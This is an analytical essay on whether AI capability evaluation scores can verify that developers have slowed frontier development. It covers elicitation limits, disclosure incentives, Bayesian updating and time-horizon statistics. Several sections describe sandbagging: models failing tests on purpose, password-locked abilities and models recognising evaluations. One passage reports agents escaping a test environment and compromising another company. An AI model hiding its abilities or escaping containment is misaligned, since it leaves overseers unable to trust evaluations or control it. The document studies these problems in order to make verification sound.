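# Capability evaluation results as evidence that an AI developer has slowed down

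## What a slowdown agreement would ask capability scores to show

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run these tests on their major models, and customers, investors, safety staff and governments read the scores. In 2026 people began to discuss also using the scores to check whether developers had slowed down. The heads of several leading AI companies said that development ought to slow down, provided that their competitors slowed down too and everyone could verify it. Capability scores are an obvious candidate for this check because the companies already publish and compare them. But the tests were designed to measure what a model can do, and a slowdown agreement needs evidence of what a developer has refrained from doing.

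### The offer to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic published a fairly precise version of the offer in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the essay is about how much of the work of building new models Anthropic's own model, Claude, already does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. If the trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Favaro and Clark would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, so that safety research and institutions can keep up. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

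Under Favaro and Clark's conditions, several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They think even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo and its inputs have many other uses. A developer that carries on while the others pause could also take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification can work, but such regimes took decades to build. One company could pause alone immediately, but they think this would mainly change who is in the lead.

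In July employees of rival companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 listed signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they say the world now lacks. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the statement as companies.

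The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly do so alone because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would do better by holding back together, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. By September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said publicly that AI development needs to slow. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the industry's proposals depended on collaboration.

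Since November, OpenAI has published its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, or the equivalent measure perplexity, shows how badly the model predicts, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki proposed "common limits", under which developers would commit not to go past a given level of perplexity, taken together with other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He conceded that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought publishing them was worthwhile.

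Outsiders could estimate the pace of progress from OpenAI's pretraining loss measurements. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to the data and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. They could not check the measurements themselves, because OpenAI had made them on a held-out dataset drawn from its own code.

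Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer could therefore make its models much better at such work while holding its loss steady. Detecting that gain requires giving the models tasks and scoring the results.

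### What the tests consist of

In SWE-bench, a well-known test of software engineering, the tester gives the model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report. The model writes a change to the code, and the project's own tests determine whether the change fixes the bug. The evaluation also includes the tools the model may use (for example, whether it can run the code before answering), the time and computing power it gets, and the rule for grading.

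A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks used to score and compare many models. It is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure gains. Favaro and Clark recount that the best models went from low single digits to saturation on SWE-bench in two years. Once a benchmark is saturated, flat scores on it don't show whether development has slowed.

A dangerous-capability evaluation has the same structure but covers an area of possible severe harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or automated AI research. Some are simple sets of questions, while others take far more work. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes one of the more demanding designs. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the key steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and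 some without, and measure how much the help raises their success rate.

Testers evaluate a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at one point in its training. A developer holds many checkpoints and releases few of them, so a score measures one checkpoint and is only indirect evidence about the company's overall capabilities. The score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, suitable tools, further training and ample computing power. For example, a model that can run the project's tests and try again will fix more bugs than the same model given a single attempt without running the tests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' published safety policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

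The most convenient measure of pace is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Favaro and Clark estimate that the doubling time has recently fallen from seven months to about four. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, but testers can run out of long tasks. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its task set could measure.

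### Four meanings of "slowed"

People do not yet agree on what a slowdown agreement would slow. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) complains that everyone talks about pacing and "no one knows what that means". He sorts the proposals into input limits, safety gates that a developer must clear before going further, and speed limits on progress. For interpreting capability scores, it is more useful to ask exactly what would slow down, though Leicht's division is sensible for drafting a law.

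A slowdown agreement could limit a company's inputs, such as computing power and staff. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the disclosure, and then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the runaway form of recursive self-improvement, by a year.

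An agreement could instead slow the capability gains themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers produce AIs above a specified capability level. Amodei stated a similar aim in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and added that he did not mean halting training or technical progress.

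A company could release fewer models. The public would notice this immediately, but the company may still be training and using new models internally as fast as before.

In the narrowest sense, slowing down means restraint in selected activities. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called the term "pacing" vague and proposed a definition. Someone first specifies which automated AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and sets thresholds for them. If a developer crosses a threshold, incentives then push its computing power and talent out of those activities, towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. IFP acknowledges that AI research paced in this way "might still involve much faster improvements in AI capabilities than today". OpenAI has already done something similar. It paused parts of its frontier-model development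 after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Capability scores bear directly on only one of these, the speed of capability gains. An auditor checking computing power should look at usage logs, because better methods can raise scores even when a developer uses less computing power, and scores can stall even when it uses more. Counting releases requires no test. Under IFP's definition, a developer could comply fully while its scores climbed faster than ever, or breach the terms in one forbidden line of research with no visible effect on its scores for some time.

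Anthropic's recent measures show that a developer can slow down in one sense without necessarily slowing down in another. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the measures, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow. These measures cut inputs, pause releases and restrict one activity. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help is a reason not to assume that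 the measures will also slow gains in capability, which is what Amodei asked for in September. Capability scores are useful here for checking whether they did.

Capability scores are harder to use as evidence of a slowdown than of a complete stop. If everyone had agreed to stop, any real gain in capability would be a breach. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeats his view that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, and most current proposals also call for a slowdown. Scores would then be expected to keep rising, and the parties would have to agree on how fast they would have risen without the agreement. They do not agree even on the current rate. IFP observed in August that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new, steeper trend since the Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

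### How the incentive turns round

Developers ordinarily gain from high scores, which attract customers and investors. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios reported talk of a "generational leap", with major gains across science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Because of this incentive, test designers have mostly worried about scores that are too high. The classic problem is contamination, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Testers respond by searching the training data for leaked material, or by keeping a private test set that developers never see.

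Under a slowdown agreement, a developer benefits from low scores. They suggest that it is complying and give its rivals no reason to resume at full speed, while the developer keeps whatever capabilities its models really have. The incentive is even stronger if the agreement uses a test result to trigger a pause, as in *Coordinated Pausing*. To lower its scores, the developer might submit an old or weak checkpoint, put little effort into elicitation, or make the model fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have tried in experiments. Searching for leaked answers does not detect any of these tactics. A private test set alone doesn't either, since a model can get secret questions wrong as easily as public ones.

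A model's loss per token can change without any change in ability because it depends on how the model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives them a lower perplexity per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day Pachocki's proposal appeared. A naive comparison would therefore place Anthropic much closer to any common limit. This difference need not be deliberate, but a developer that wanted to look further from the limit could use longer tokens. Measuring per character instead would close this particular gap.

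Developers already have some incentive to score low, because their own safety frameworks require them to add safeguards when a model shows a specified dangerous capability, for example in biology or hacking. Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices accordingly includes checking for contamination, which can inflate scores, and confirming that a low score reflects limited ability rather than refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. But the developer runs these checks on its own model to inform its own decisions. Under a slowdown agreement, a rival reading the same score would have to trust that the developer had looked hard for a result it did not want. This is one reason Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators with employee-like access to the whole company.

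A company can hardly report low scores for a model it sells if thousands of programmers find that model excellent. This check on underreporting covers only models on sale. It is weakest when a company has paused releases, because no customers can then contradict the scores reported for its newest checkpoints.

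## What a low score can and cannot prove

If a model fixes a difficult bug in a test, it can fix that bug. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. A low score therefore shows only that the test did not bring out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, likewise treats the results as an estimate of the lower bound.

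Scores can prove a breach of a slowdown agreement more easily than they can prove compliance. Suppose the parties promise not to build, before 2028, a model that can complete software tasks that take a person a month. If a developer's model completes such tasks in a confirmed run, the developer has broken the promise, but a failed run doesn't prove that the developer has kept it.

Even a high score needs some checking, because leaked answers can produce one. A high score also doesn't show when the model acquired the ability, since better prompts can raise an old model's score. If the agreement limits the rate of improvement but sets no ceiling, a high score is a breach only when it exceeds what that rate allows. Someone also has to run the test and report the result, which a developer in breach will not volunteer to do.

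### Disclosure and silence

Economists have a well-known argument that people with something to prove will prove it, even if nobody forces them to. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses the example of a salesman who earns a commission and knows more about his product than the buyer does. He may withhold any of his data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, whose version appeared as *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

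For example, if ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10 and all of them keep quiet, buyers will assume the average, 5.5. The seller of the best product loses by this, so he proves his quality is 10. The average among the silent sellers drops to 5, and now the seller with quality 9 gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst seller is left, with nothing to gain from disclosure. Buyers who understand this treat any silence as very bad news, and Milgrom proves that the seller's best response to such buyers is full disclosure.

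Rivals could apply the same scepticism to an AI developer, treating a company that publishes no scores as one that is racing ahead. This might well push it to publish some. But disclosure works on sellers because the best seller has proof that no other seller can produce, and a developer that has slowed down has no such proof. It has low scores to show, and a developer that is racing can produce those too. Only a high score would distinguish the two, and the racing developer, which could produce one, wants to hide it.

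Milgrom's result also depends on the buyer being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". In his variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer with many checkpoints and benchmarks is in a similar position, except that it would choose the least impressive results. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many results the developer had to choose from, but they usually don't. Milgrom suggested modelling concealment by leaving the buyer unsure how much data the salesman has, but did not pursue the idea.

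Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, provided a more suitable framework, in which the messages an agent can send depend on what the agent is really like. For example, someone with three diplomas can show three or fewer, but someone with one cannot show three. Economists designing rules for people with private information usually rely on the revelation principle, which says that any outcome a scheme can achieve can also be achieved by asking people directly and giving them no reason to lie. Green and Laffont identified when this principle still holds if people can send only some of the messages.

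Forty years later, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applied the idea to AI evaluations. The paper starts from the premise that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". A strong model can pass for a weak one by failing tests, but the reverse is impossible. The paper treats the AI model itself as the agent, which may have preferences of its own. But a developer with a strong model has the same options, so the reasoning about incentives applies fairly well to developers too.

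One of their examples shows when testing is worthwhile. A designer limits how far a model may act, for example with a spending cap, and bases the cap on the model's test results. Each model has a capability *c* between 0 and 1 and a bias *b*, which is how far it would overshoot what the designer wants. If the designer knew both, the best cap would be the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*. Suppose first that stronger models are less biased. Then a stronger model gets a looser cap, so it has no reason to fail on purpose, and the designer does as well as if she knew both values.

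Now suppose bias rises with capability, following *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. A model with capability 1 has a bias of 0.30 and should get a cap of 0.70, while a model with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and should get a cap of 0.78. These caps will not work, because the stronger model can get the looser one by failing the harder tests on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can then do no better than give every model the same cap, and that the evaluation adds nothing.

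A slowdown agreement that tightens its limits as scores rise resembles the second case. Developers would have a reason to show their full ability only if higher scores earned them more freedom, and a capability limit is meant to do the opposite.

### How far a flat score should change a rival's mind

The incentive to hide changes how strongly a low score supports the conclusion that a company has slowed down, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose company A thinks company B is equally likely to have slowed down or to be racing. The chance that B's next score will be flat, meaning no higher than the agreed pace allows, is 90% if B slowed and 10% if B raced and reported honestly. If the score is flat, A's belief that B slowed should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

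But a racing B might hide its gains half the time, and hiding might produce a flat score 90% of the time. A racing B would then have a flat score with probability half of 10% plus half of 90%, which is 50%. A's belief that B has slowed rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If a racing B would always hide its gains, a flat score is equally likely whether B has slowed or is racing, and A's belief stays at 50%.

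| Chance that a racing B hides its gains | Belief that B slowed, after one flat score | Most that any number of flat scores can support | Belief that B is racing, after one high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | close to 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| 50% | 64% | 67% | 83% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Hiding weakens high scores as evidence less than it weakens flat ones. If a racing B would hide half the time, A can still be 83% confident that B is racing after seeing a high score. A high score stops being evidence only in the last row, where a hiding B gets a high score by mistake exactly as often as a slowed B gets one by chance.

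The third column assumes that a company which hides its gains on one test will hide them on the next. Repeated flat scores can then rule out a company that is racing openly, but not one that is racing and hiding its gains. With hiding at 50%, the first flat score raises A to 64%, and a hundred more would not raise it past 67%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a general version of this point about models that recognise a test. If a single strategic choice by the model determines all its answers, the answers together can't carry more information than that choice does.

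These probabilities are invented. The most important one is the chance that B hides its gains, and A would have to estimate it from evidence other than the scores. A could look at how much B would benefit from hiding them, how many employees would have to keep the secret, and what access outsiders have. Evidence that lowers this chance from 50% to 10% would help A more than any number of further flat scores.

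### Counting failures

Even if a model performs as well as it can, failing every trial doesn't prove that its true success rate is zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of failing all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 7% for 41 trials. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

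The upper bound falls slowly as trials are added. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on an AI evaluation procedure, applies the same formula to wrongly admitted signals. Finding none in 20 trials gives a bound of 13.9%, and finding none in 54 gives 5.4%. Kaur calculates that no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a popular safety benchmark, gives a bound of 0.57%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

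Whether a 7% success rate is low enough depends on how the developer would use the model. A developer that wants a piece of code can let its model try many times and keep the version that passes the tests. At 7%, fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. So a model that failed 41 times in a row could still be quite useful to a developer willing to run many attempts.

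The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and often they are not. Test writers produce many questions from one template, and a model that fails the first version will probably fail the others. Kaur gives the usual correction, under which a test with ten questions per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them provides only about as much information as an independent test half its size. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model can fail every exercise in a set and still do well at real work if the exercises don't resemble that work closely.

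In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that testers readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They treat the claim that an ability is absent as a hypothesis test. The tester first sets a threshold, the success rate at which the ability would matter, and then assumes that the model is at or above it. The tester may call the ability absent only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

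When the model never succeeds, the calculation reduces to the formula above. The exact test also covers models that sometimes succeed. One success in 41 trials, for instance, raises the upper bound from 7% to about 11%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which show how likely a test of a given size is to clear a model that lacks the ability.

Their second tool, the sequential probability ratio test, lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. The tester updates a running likelihood ratio after every trial. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate, and a model without the ability would still succeed by luck 1% of the time. A failure is 1.1 times as likely (0.99 / 0.90) from a model without the ability as from one at the threshold, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.1. Each success multiplies it by one tenth (0.01 / 0.10). The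 tester clears the model if the ratio rises above an upper limit fixed in advance, and refuses to clear it if the ratio falls below a lower one. When the model lacks the ability, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same guarantees.

Each additional capability tested is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections, Bonferroni and Simes. Bonferroni, the simpler and stricter of the two, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and an overall error rate of 5%, each test is allowed a 0.5% error rate, and 41 straight failures support a bound of 12% instead of 7%.

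A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a dangerous capability were statistically underpowered, with too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. If a policy needs assurance that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, 41 trials cannot provide it, even if the model fails all of them. Incomplete reporting is another obstacle. In nine public disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

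Kaur argues that negative results are stronger evidence than all of this might suggest, and for common abilities the arithmetic supports her. In her example, a tester compares a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts with one that does so on 0.5%. Seeing no harmful output on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 14. If both rates were ten times lower, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.3. A model that could complete half of a set of tasks, and was trying, would have less than one chance in a trillion of failing 41 in a row. Most comparisons of pace concern common abilities, so for a slowdown agreement sample size is a fairly minor worry, much smaller than whether the model was trying.

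### Why more trials do not reveal a hidden ability

Each calculation above estimates how often the model succeeds under test conditions. If the model or its developer is holding the ability back, that rate may be zero however able the model is, and more trials will only estimate the zero more precisely. Forty-one failures bound the success rate in the test at 7%, and four million would bound it at less than one in a million, but neither bound applies to what the model can do after the test.

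One safeguard is a positive control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and counts how often the procedure finds it. Kaur thinks no one can weigh a negative result without this number, and says that laboratories almost never report it. In one of her illustrations, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to draw out harmful behaviour) succeeds against 90% of models that have the ability and 10% of those that do not. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by nine. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of models without the ability, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. However, the reference model does not hide its ability, so if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently, the control makes the procedure look better than it is.

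Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a stronger limit. He describes the model and the tester by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. If the model draws finer distinctions than the tester, it can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. It can't pass as a stronger model, because it has to answer two inputs the same way if they look the same to it, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. Tests can therefore establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. If the imitation of a weaker model is exact, no tester who sees only the model's behaviour can detect it, however hard they try to draw out the model's ability.

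Real models may not be able to imitate weaker ones exactly. Mahran's theory doesn't cover whether they can work out which answers a weaker model would give, so experiments on sandbagging are needed to find out how well they do this in practice. A developer can avoid this difficulty by submitting an old checkpoint, because the answers then come from a model that really is weaker. No analysis of those answers can reveal that a stronger checkpoint exists.

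A model can also hide an ability in most situations, for example by using it only after a secret password. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, studied when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Random sampling works for estimating the average score on tasks drawn from a known distribution, however the model works internally, but it can fail badly for a claim about every task, because all of the model's errors may be on tasks that nobody tested. They show that for some simple classes of program, the number of queries needed to rule this out grows exponentially with the length of the input. The same reasoning applies to a model that fails every task without the password.

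Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can show that a model lacks an ability only if we assume the model cooperated. Under his theory, evaluators can still make progress by adding sources of information that the model cannot influence and checking them against each other. In a slowdown agreement, those sources would also have to be outside the developer's control.

### Whether a test can ever set an upper limit

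Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue more concretely for their conclusion about upper bounds. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they list what must be true for a model's failure on a test to be reassuring. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways a model could do harm. The test tasks must be good proxies, so that a model that fails them could not succeed at the real task by another route. And the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to require developers to publish and defend the assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

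Predicting the abilities of future models takes even more assumptions. Developers typically plan to test for precursors, milder abilities expected to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do come first, and early enough for a periodic test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous basis for either assumption, so a low score today is also weak evidence about a developer's next model.

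Their second paper is about elicitation. There is no principled way to tell whether a tester has reached the limit of what a model can do, and new tools or further training may always get more out of it. In the example they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities at first, and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools. They add that a model may pick up missing skills from material it reads during a task, so even failing every component of a dangerous task doesn't prove that it can't do the whole task.

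Testers need to find a model's true limit unless the worry is that criminals will misuse it. In that case, testers only need to be better than the criminals at getting results from the model, and they may have the advantage of being able to train it further or use a version without safety training. That is not enough if the worry is that the model will act on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at drawing them out.

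The exception doesn't cover a slowdown agreement either. The outside tester would have to be better at getting high scores from the model than the developer, which trained the model, knows its weaknesses and has far more computing power. If the tester fails to get a high score, that doesn't show the developer would fail too.

Other researchers think strong elicitation can support an upper bound in some circumstances. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces such a bound, and treats its reliability as a messy empirical question. For human misuse, it compares the testers' skill and labour with those of the people they stand in for, much as Barnett and Thiergart do. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might use a model, but they don't outmatch the whole open-source community,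 so testers should repeat the evaluation as public methods improve.

To test a model that might be holding back, Redwood Research relies on training it specifically on the dangerous task. This works only if a model that would underperform in the final test also underperforms during training, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail. If the tester has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may hold back on just one of the other five. If the model is better than people at the task, human graders may not notice that it could have done more. Even if training doesn't bring out the model's full ability, the score can still give an upper bound on it, as long as the tester leaves a safety margin for what the training missed.

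Other defences of negative results depend heavily on how far the model is below the danger level. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify that a system is safe, rates dangerous-capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence when that margin is large. For example, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even with any plausible improvement in tools. The UK AI Security Institute similarly thinks that arguments that a system is too weak to be dangerous are good for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the threshold.

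An agreement with a fixed ceiling could use such a margin. If a model fails even one-hour tasks after people with full access have tried seriously to elicit its capabilities, it is reasonable to conclude that this checkpoint cannot carry out month-long projects. Barnett and Thiergart similarly recommend setting the "red lines" that halt development well below the level that would be appropriate if evaluations were reliable.

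An agreement to slow the pace has much less room for a margin. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and if they double every eight months, they grow a little under threefold. A tester who underestimates a racing developer's latest model by a factor of three would mistake the faster pace for the slower one. The gain from better tools in the GPT-4 Turbo example was much larger than threefold, though it was a gain in success rate, not time horizon. The argument from a wide margin is also weakest for developers at the frontier, because their models are closest to any threshold worth setting.

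## How long a change of pace takes to appear in a series of scores

A slowdown would take months to show in a developer's scores, even if every developer tested its models honestly and thoroughly and published every result. Each score has a measurement error, and a slowdown shows only once the developer's scores are below its old trend by more than that error. With the error METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, a single new score would show a halved pace after about 11 months and a complete stop after about five. These figures assume that the test has tasks hard enough for the newest models, which was not true for much of 2026.

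### From test runs to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They first paid skilled people to do a set of tasks and timed them. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a trading simulator by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.

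A model then attempts every task several times. It succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues put at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates each horizon without using release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to follow an exponential trend.

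### Why a single estimate is so uncertain

METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore mainly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set. In a March research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) said this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and few of them are long.

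Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public. The drop was almost entirely due to a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop was just the noise to expect from so few long tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, the drop equals about three months of progress.

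A real improvement in reliability could also look like a small decline in capability. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

The task lengths are also uncertain, and METR's intervals don't account for this. The note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. In the enlarged task set that METR (2026) released in January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including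 this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%.

Running a model more often on the same tasks does little to reduce the uncertainty in its score. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Adding tasks does reduce the uncertainty: METR doubled its number of long tasks in January, which lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

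### The delay, worked through

METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview has a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If the error is log-normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors. One standard error is then 2.7 / 3.92, or about 0.7 doublings.

Suppose a developer's horizon has been doubling every four months and then starts doubling every eight. After *t* months, the old trend would have added *t*/4 doublings, but the developer has added only *t*/8. The gap is *t*/8 doublings, so it grows by one doubling every eight months. The old trend falls outside the new score's 95% interval once the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 1.35 doublings, which takes 1.35 × 8, or about 11 months. If the horizon stops growing completely, the gap grows by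 one doubling every four months and passes that threshold after 1.35 × 4, or a little over five months.

A developer whose score starts at 16 hours would reach about 104 hours after 11 months at the old pace, or about 41 hours at half that pace. An equally wide interval around 41 hours runs from 16, which would mean no progress, to 104, which would mean the old pace had continued. After 11 months, then, the score can only just rule out both an unchanged pace and a complete stop.

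The same calculation for other published intervals gives quite different waits:

| Model | 95% interval | Standard error, in doublings | Months to show a halved pace | Months to show a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32 to 106 minutes | 0.44 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original task set | 1.8 to 21 hours | 0.90 | 14 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged task set | 2.8 to 12 hours | 0.54 | 8 | 4 |
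| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.93 | 15 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 0.69 | 11 | 5 |

For Opus 4.5, the extra long tasks cut the time a halved pace would take to appear in the scores from 14 months to eight. For Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, that time was back up to 15 months. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6's interval was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated.

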